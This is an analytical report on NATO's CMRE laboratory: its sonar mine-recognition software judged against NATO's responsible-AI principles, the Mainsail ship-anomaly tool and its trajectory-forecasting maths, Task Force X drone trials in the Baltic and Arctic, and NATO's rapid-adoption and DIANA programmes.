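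*Reliability.* The 90% detection rate applies only to the conditions in which testers measured it. To follow the principle, a development team would need to specify the sonar, mine types, depths and seabeds that the software is meant for, and test it in those conditions at locations not included in the training data. The team would have to repeat the tests after retraining, because the principle covers the software's entire life. According to the European Defence Agency, developers typically train and test military models on only a few curated datasets.

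*Traceability.* If a ship later hits one of the three missed mines, investigators will need the original image, its position, the score, the alarm threshold, the software version and a record of the training data. They could then tell whether the detector skipped the mine, the classifier scored it too low or an operator dismissed the alarm. CMRE has some of the necessary tools. In 2022 its system automatically produced human-readable mission reports, and in 2025 a prototype "data fusion cell" managed all the mine warfare data at the exercises in Portugal. CMRE does not say whether either records software versions and training data.

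*Governability* requires that operators be able to notice when the software starts to fail and stop relying on it. During a mission, they would easily notice the rise from 59 alarms to 156, but not the fall from nine mines found to seven, because they would not know how many mines were there. One remedy is to lay dummy mines at known positions and check how many the software finds.

Another option is to measure image quality. Pailhas and colleagues tested a network on MUSCLE that estimated image quality as well as classifying contacts. Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20%, with a slight loss of real targets. In the example, this would remove about ten of the 50 false alarms. The vehicle would also need a built-in rule, such as surfacing for instructions when alarms exceed a set rate, because an operator may be unable to reach it quickly while it is submerged.

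In mine recognition, bias mitigation overlaps with reliability. NATO's further guidance on bias concerns personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, but the more likely problem in a mine classifier is a data set with plenty of sandy seabed and too little rock or mud.

The French navy still relied mostly on human operators ashore to classify sonar data once it had been recovered from the vehicle, a French officer told Gosselin-Malo (2025) for *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*. He described AI on the drones as the next phase.

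### New data, a drone and a simulator

Better testing and training both require more labelled images. Williams (2023) explains in *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* that these are slow and expensive to collect at sea, and that the problem recurs with each new sensor. Nguyen listed scarce and poor-quality data among NATO's main difficulties with AI and suggested using exercises such as REPMUS to build a shared pool of underwater data.

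In 2025 CMRE ran a trial, SEPIEX25, that collected data at sea to help new sonar technologies recognise mines automatically, according to CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare*. ACT funds the programme, and 23 outside participants from seven NATO countries took part. CMRE is also developing a standard format for exchanging sonar data, which would help navies pool their images. How much SEPIEX25 makes recognition more reliable depends on how many kinds of seabed and mine it covered, and CMRE has given no figures for either.

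CMRE's aerial drone ASTROFLY carries software that detects and classifies mines drifting on the surface. CMRE demonstrated it in Portugal in September 2025. At an ACT event in Istanbul that October, a CMRE drone found drifting mines, tracked them and reported their positions autonomously. The demonstrations showed that the whole process can run on a drone, but without detection and false-alarm rates it is hard to judge how often the drone would miss a mine among waves, floating debris and birds.

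CHOBIN, CMRE's simulator for the Italian Navy, relates more directly to the strategy's section on testing. CMRE says the simulator is meant to support testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for different kinds of autonomous underwater systems, and released a prototype, version 1.1, in 2025. It can connect to other NATO simulators and uses STANAG 4817.

A simulator can run hundreds of missions in conditions that would be expensive or dangerous to arrange at sea. But if its artificial seabed leaves out features that confuse a classifier, the software can pass every simulated mission and still fail in the water. Testers would need to compare the simulated results with those from trials on real seabeds.

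CHOBIN's purpose matches the 2024 strategy, but its customer is the Italian defence ministry, and CMRE does not present it as part of NATO's TEVV landscape. CMRE was also interested in such tools before the revision. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes a "digital ocean", a simulated environment for testing, verifying and validating autonomous maritime systems.

### The principles at CMRE and the case for voluntary rules

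CMRE comes closest to a public commitment in the same annual report, where its director, Eric Pouliquen, promised to enforce ethics and safety so that research is conducted "responsibly and ethically" and in accordance with all NATO policies. Those policies presumably include the Principles of Responsible Use, but he did not name them or mention AI. CMRE's 2025 accounts of SEPIEX25, ASTROFLY and CHOBIN do not mention the principles either, and CMRE appears not to have published a self-assessment of its mine recognition software. By contrast, the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) cites the principles as its guide to responsible use.

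CMRE may have carried out an assessment without publishing it. Its research includes practices that fit the principles, such as tests at sea and image-quality scores. But engineers have good reasons to use these practices anyway, so their use is not evidence that the principles influenced the work.

Critics have long argued that high-level principles are hard to put into practice. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a frequent gap between stating goals for responsible AI and acting on them. NATO's arrangements are open to this criticism because project leaders assess themselves and allies can decline to use the board's tools. Issuing the planned certification standard would only partly help, because it is a process standard, which would certify how a team works. Developers could be certified as having tested a mine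 classifier properly without having to meet any minimum detection rate.

Supporters see the principles as a way to shape how others use military AI. For *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) interviewed officials in Brussels and found a widespread view that allied investment would steer the technology towards democratic values and human rights. NATO also needs the help of private companies, some of which are reluctant to do military work. When Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in October 2022 not to weaponise their products, NATO officials began to think about how to improve the alliance's reputation with such firms. Voluntary principles also suit an alliance in which members keep control of their own forces and some already have national rules.

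These are good reasons to have shared principles, but there still needs to be evidence that people follow them. Some of that evidence can be public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the ministry's work on responsible AI as part of a commitment to transparency. Minehunting does require some secrecy, because an enemy who knew the detection rate on each type of seabed could lay mines where the software performs worst. CMRE could keep those rates classified, have outside experts with security clearance review them, and still disclose that the review took place and which principles it covered.

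## From research to naval operations since 2024: Mainsail, Task Force X and DIANA

CMRE has shown its mine recognition software mainly in trials and exercises, but staff at Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM) now use the centre's Mainsail software every day to spot ships that behave oddly near undersea cables and pipelines. Damage to cables and pipelines created the demand for Mainsail and also led NATO to send dozens of drones to the Baltic under a programme called Task Force X.

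### From Nord Stream to daily use

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic. By February 2023, a team made up mostly of CMRE scientists had analysed ship movements around that incident and two others. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023) argued that underwater vehicles could not monitor everything on the seabed, which includes more than 400 active cables totalling at least 1.3 million kilometres. It proposed combining data from the seabed, the surface and satellites. ACT and NATO's chief scientist helped fund the work.

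More damage followed, to the Balticconnector gas pipeline in 2023 and to Baltic cables in 2024. A Finnish official quoted in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X Baltic* (2025) put the cost of one incident involving the Estlink power connection at about €200 million. But fishing and anchoring accidents cause more than half of cable damage, according to Soldi and colleagues, so a monitoring tool has to distinguish rare deliberate acts from many innocent ones.

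Mainsail came out of ACT's Innovation Continuum, an annual series of activities that takes new technology from an idea to a demonstration. ACT presented the software in October 2024 at SHINE, the series' final event. According to CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*, the tool puts into practice several years of research that ACT had funded. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Mainsail* (2025), a Royal Navy officer at MARCOM praised the results of "just a few months of development", but those months covered only the last stage of the work.

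ACT lists satellite images, sonar and underwater sensors among Mainsail's data sources. The software almost certainly also uses data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), since it displays the movements of individual civilian ships. Larger ships must broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through AIS, which was designed to prevent collisions. A crew can switch AIS off or send false data.

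Mainsail automatically raises alerts about suspicious ships. Staff at MARCOM's centre for the security of undersea infrastructure then assess the alerts. In 2025 they asked CMRE for more data sources, a way to replay a ship's track, a display of incidents and better handling of alerts.

MARCOM could send a ship from NATO's standing forces to take a closer look, but its legal options depend on where the suspect is. A coastal state has full jurisdiction over cables and pipes within 12 nautical miles of its shore. Soldi and colleagues note that farther out, it is unclear who is responsible for protecting them.

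### How software can tell that a ship is behaving oddly

CMRE and ACT do not appear to have published which algorithms Mainsail runs, but CMRE's research papers describe several methods that would suit the task. The simplest is a filter that selects ships that have moved slowly near a pipeline for longer than a set time. A more sensitive method forecasts a ship's position and measures how far the ship is from it.

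For forecasts several hours ahead, CMRE's researchers use a *mean-reverting* model, known in mathematics as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Millefiori, Braca and two colleagues published a version for ships in 2016. Along one axis, the ship's velocity *v* changes according to

dv = −γ(v − u)dt + σdW.

Here *u* is the ship's usual velocity, γ sets how strongly the velocity is pulled back to it, and σdW stands for random disturbances such as wind, waves and small steering corrections. A ship slowed by a gust soon returns to its usual speed. In a model without this pull, each disturbance changes the velocity permanently, so errors build up much faster.

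If the starting position and velocity are known exactly, the variance of the forecast position after time *t* is

σ²/(2γ³) × [2γt − 3 + 4e^(−γt) − e^(−2γt)]

with the pull, and σ²t³/3 without it. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, for the illustrative values σ = 0.01 m/s^1.5 and 1/γ = 600 seconds.

| Forecast | With the pull | Without the pull |
|---|---|---|
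| 1 hour | about 310 m | about 1,250 m |
| 3 hours | about 600 m | about 6.5 km |
| 12 hours | about 1.2 km | about 52 km |

If a ship is 900 metres from its forecast position after an hour, that deviation is unusual only under the mean-reverting model. With that model's pull, 900 metres is 2.9 standard deviations, and only about 0.4% of ships sailing normally would be so far off. Without the pull, it is 0.7 standard deviations, and almost half of them would be.

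The forecast also fails if *u* is wrong, for instance when a ship makes a routine turn. CMRE therefore used past AIS data to learn where ships usually turn. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which an algorithm searched 19,009 ship tracks and found 162,662 points where a ship had changed course or speed. It grouped these points into 2,286 clusters, then merged and pruned the clusters into a network of 99 waypoints and 401 routes. The model lets *u* change only at waypoints, so a turn anywhere else counts as a deviation.

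*Deep Learning Methods for Vessel Trajectory Prediction based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) instead trains neural networks on past AIS tracks to predict a ship's next positions, without a hand-written equation of motion. According to the paper, the mean-reverting model works particularly well over long periods for ships that are not manoeuvring.

### False alarms and hidden ships

A ship's unusual track is weak evidence of sabotage. Soldi and colleagues found that a large ship repeatedly drifted near the Nord Stream pipelines at less than three knots in the days before the explosions. It might have been searching for the pipelines or waiting for orders. When a cable to the Shetland Islands broke in October 2022, the tracks showed a fishing boat crossing the cable's route several times, and trawling was the likely cause.

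The third case shows how a forecast can help when a ship stops transmitting. In December 2022 Italian media reported that a large ship had stopped above a gas pipeline and a cable in the Strait of Otranto. Its AIS data had a gap of more than 21 hours. A radar satellite imaged the strait about three hours into the gap, and the team used the mean-reverting model to calculate where the ship should have been by then. Two stationary ships without matching AIS signals lay inside the forecast area, which narrowed the search to two candidates. The method could not show which was the right one or what it was doing there.

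Even a good model produces many false alarms when it checks many ships. If software checks 500 ships every hour and raises an alert at 900 metres, the 0.4% rate from the example gives about 48 alerts a day, even when every ship is sailing normally. Raising the threshold to 1,250 metres would cut this to less than one a day, but the software would miss a ship that strayed by a kilometre. Real traffic would probably cause more alerts, because ships also break down, shelter from storms and avoid each other.

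Sabotage is also so rare that an algorithm has few examples to learn from. Soldi and colleagues doubt that machine learning alone can predict it, and suggest adding rules written by experts. One rule would compare a ship's reported status, such as "at anchor", with its actual movement. These rules also make it easier to explain an alert to the person who has to act on it.

Hans Liwång of the Swedish Defence University made a different criticism from Min's in *New NATO AI tool can flag vessels behaving suspiciously*. He thought such tools could work for events on the surface, such as collisions, but said they had very little information about the seabed. In his view, countries cannot legally place military sensors outside their national waters, and their best protection is spare cables and alternative routes.

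CMRE tested a partial remedy at sea in 2025. A single hydrophone recorded the noise of several ships, an AI algorithm on the sensor platform estimated how far away each one was, and Mainsail showed the results to operators in real time. Estimating distance from sound is difficult because a quiet ship nearby can sound as loud as a noisy one far away. Without a direction, the distance places the ship only on a circle around the sensor. That is still enough to expose some false AIS positions and to detect a ship whose transmitter is off. CMRE has not published the algorithm or the size of its errors, so it is unclear how precisely the system could locate a ship relative to a cable.

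### A prototype in daily use

CMRE calls Mainsail an "operational prototype". NATO's reliability principle calls for a defined purpose and continued testing, but it does not forbid using a prototype. Mainsail has the clear purpose of drawing an analyst's attention to a ship. A false alert takes up some of the analyst's time, and nobody has to board a ship just because the software flagged it.

Missed threats are harder to deal with. If staff take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well, they may look less closely at other information. The software also keeps changing, and each new data source or alert setting can alter the error rates, so earlier tests may no longer apply. In 2025 MARCOM paid CMRE for "hardening and production readiness", which suggests that Mainsail was not yet a finished product. CMRE's director, Eric Pouliquen, said in a NATO video that the tool worked very well,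 but that "something very robust" would come in the not-so-distant future.

CMRE reports that Mainsail detected ships behaving abnormally near simulated infrastructure at the 2025 exercises in Portugal. The test was useful because the organisers could know which ships were supposed to look suspicious. CMRE gives no count of correct, false or missed alerts from the exercises or from daily use. MARCOM could collect these figures by recording analysts' verdict on each alert and by staging more incidents to find out what the software misses.

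### Task Force X in the Baltic

Mainsail analyses data, and Task Force X supplies more of it. ACT set up Task Force X in early 2025 to use commercial and national drones alongside warships. In a press release quoted in *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), ACT's commander, Admiral Pierre Vandier, said the programme would fill gaps in surveillance, particularly where AIS provides no coverage. The first trials took place near Denmark in February 2025.

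The main Baltic deployment ran from 9 to 27 June 2025. Naval News' *NATO’s Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response* (2025) describes drones operating from the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Finland. CMRE brought its own vehicles and the research ship *Alliance*, which led the underwater work. For this work, CMRE had quickly adapted a network of vehicles from its anti-submarine research. Its C3MRE software combined the drones' reports into a shared picture, and Mainsail analysed the data. The organisers streamed the results live to NATO's summit in The Hague.

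*Task Force X-Baltic* (2026), by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), reports that more than 70 systems took part and tracked hundreds of ships a day, including Russian military vessels. The systems were available 75% of the time for eight hours a day. If that means six working hours out of 24, keeping one drone on station around the clock would take about four drones. ACT also says the uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage by frigates, but does not explain what the comparison includes. A frigate can stop and board a ship, for example, which a surveillance drone cannot.

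The trial was also supposed to lead to purchases. NATO wanted to recommend a pool of equipment from which Baltic countries could buy working systems by June 2026. In February 2026 eight allies signed a letter of intent to move from experimental fleets to drones that they would own and NATO could task. The trial had shown that the drones could work together, but in June ACT was still describing national procurement as a "necessary phase two".

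### The Arctic plan

CMRE has a larger role in the next project. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X-Arctic* (2026) names the laboratory as technical lead, responsible for delivering the mission. ACT directs the project and MARCOM fits it into naval operations. ACT is also increasing its investment in CMRE by 18% in 2026 to build partnerships for the project. Based on the laboratory's 2024 revenue, the increase would be at least €5 million.

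*Alliance* left La Spezia on 6 June 2026 for three weeks of trials off Iceland, the first part of an 18-month programme. The team worked on combining sensors to detect targets on and below the surface. It planned further tests at the REPMUS exercise in September, smaller trials in spring 2027 and a full demonstration that summer. NATO says the uncrewed systems will operate "under ultimate human control" but doesn't specify which decisions a person must make.

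The Baltic trials began before NATO's leaders agreed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which now covers them. The Arctic project, which also falls under the plan, began afterwards, and ACT gave CMRE the job and extra money to do it. The Arctic project is therefore stronger evidence of a link between policy and the laboratory's work than the 2018 drone initiative or the AI principles.

### The 24-month target

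NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which allied leaders endorsed on 25 June, gives countries a general maximum of 24 months from identifying a need to buying a new product and integrating it into their forces. They aim to spend about three months on market research and, once they have found a possible solution, up to 12 months on testing and integration. The limits can vary with the product's type and maturity. Each country is responsible for carrying out the plan, which contains no penalty for being late.

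Mainsail predates the plan, but it shows how much a project's measured length depends on the starting date chosen. CMRE and ACT demonstrated the prototype 25 months after the Nord Stream explosions, but only a few months after they began to develop it. The research on forecasting ship movements was much older, and a two-year deadline is more realistic when a laboratory has already done the science.

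The plan supports faster testing in three ways. Task Force X puts equipment into real operations. NATO Innovation Ranges are permanent sites where companies can test products repeatedly in realistic conditions. Six countries (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) agreed to set up the network of ranges in June 2025, and Finland held the first event that December. Innovation badges are meant to show buyers how far NATO or an ally has tested a product. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reported that NATO planned to award the first badges by September 2026, but NATO's timeline of milestones, updated in November, does not list any.

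At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO leaders agreed to link experiments, where relevant, to contracts identified in advance, so that a country can quickly buy what has worked. This addresses the gap between testing and adoption that Shephard had pointed out a month earlier. The leaders also launched the NATO Engine, which matches companies that lack production capacity with factories that have some to spare.

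The summit's list of priorities for industry is less helpful to CMRE's field. NATO named large land formations, air and missile defence, long-range strikes, medical care and logistics. None of these is specifically maritime, although logistics could include ships. A small company that makes underwater sensors still has to find out from individual navies what they intend to buy.

### How DIANA chooses and tests companies

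NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, gives such companies another way to work with the alliance. It publishes a defence problem, invites companies to compete and supports the ones it selects. In its first round, in 2023, it accepted 44 of more than 1,300 applicants. Since 2024 its network has included 182 test centres.

DIANA's *Challenging tradition with novel technologies in Maritime Operations* (2026) describes companies working on mines, submarines, harbour protection and surveillance of the open sea. The American company Stratesea Technologies makes software that recognises mines in sonar images and combines data from several sensors to reduce false alarms. Norway's Unplugged is adapting underwater chargers from the oil and gas industry so that vehicles can recharge without surfacing. In June 2026 the companies were refining their products and preparing for technical evaluation, risk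 assessment and NATO exercises.

Many of them make one part of a larger system, so a good test also has to show whether the part works with a navy's existing equipment. If it does, DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service can shorten procurement. According to NATO, a country can buy a product after a successful prototype demonstration without holding another competition. The demonstration may therefore be the last time a buyer compares the product with alternatives.

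CMRE and DIANA work together. CMRE's *Task Force X-Arctic Calls in Reykjavik* (2026) names two companies from DIANA's programme, Iceland's Hefring Marine and Finland's Kelluu, whose equipment CMRE included in the Arctic trials.

It is less certain whether CMRE has a formal position in DIANA. The best hint is in Seafuture's *Conferences Programme* (2023), which lists a talk by CMRE's deputy director on subjects including the laboratory's "role within DIANA initiative" but does not say what the role was. The German institute Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Ocean Lab* describes itself as a registered DIANA test centre. CMRE does not make that claim in its accounts of the Arctic project, and DIANA does not mention CMRE in its account of the maritime challenge. The public evidence therefore supports a working relationship in Task Force X-Arctic, but not an official status in DIANA.

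CMRE would be well placed to do more because it has years of sonar images from many exercises. It could use them to test software like Stratesea's on seabeds the company has never seen.

### Speed and fuller testing

"What matters most is not innovation alone, but adoption," Vandier says in JATEC's *Beacon Projects Help NATO Move Faster From Innovation to Operational Impact*. Pouliquen argues for speed because saboteurs have used different methods, from explosives to dragged anchors, and a tool that takes ten years to perfect may be designed for the wrong one. Early use can also improve a product. MARCOM's staff asked for better alert handling after working with Mainsail, and more time in the laboratory might not have revealed the problem.

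At a London conference in October 2026, Commodore David Burton, who directs a multinational anti-submarine programme, argued for fuller testing. "Standards alone are not good enough," he said, according to *Britain leads biggest NATO undersea effort since Cold War* (Allison, 2026). He wants a shared test environment where allies can check that their systems work together. Otherwise, he expects the rapid growth in drones to leave navies with equipment that cannot connect.

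A tight schedule can also leave out tests in the hardest conditions. ACT cites the Arctic's extreme weather and long periods of darkness as reasons for using satellites there, but its timeline lists trials only in summer, September and spring. NATO did say that testing would continue throughout 2026, so the timeline may omit some winter trials. If there were none, a successful demonstration in summer 2027 would show little about how the drones cope with ice and darkness in January.

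The amount of testing a system needs should depend on the consequences of its errors. It was reasonable to give MARCOM an early version of Mainsail, because analysts check its alerts and can still use their other sources. A mine classifier used to decide whether a shipping lane is safe, or a crewless boat that steers itself through a busy strait, could kill people the first time it fails. For these systems, navies should be free to exceed the 12-month target for testing. The action plan allows for this, since its deadlines apply only "in general" and the extra risks it accepts are in procurement and procedure. It also keeps the Principles of Responsible Use in force, so an ally could not use the plan to justify shortening safety tests to meet the deadline.
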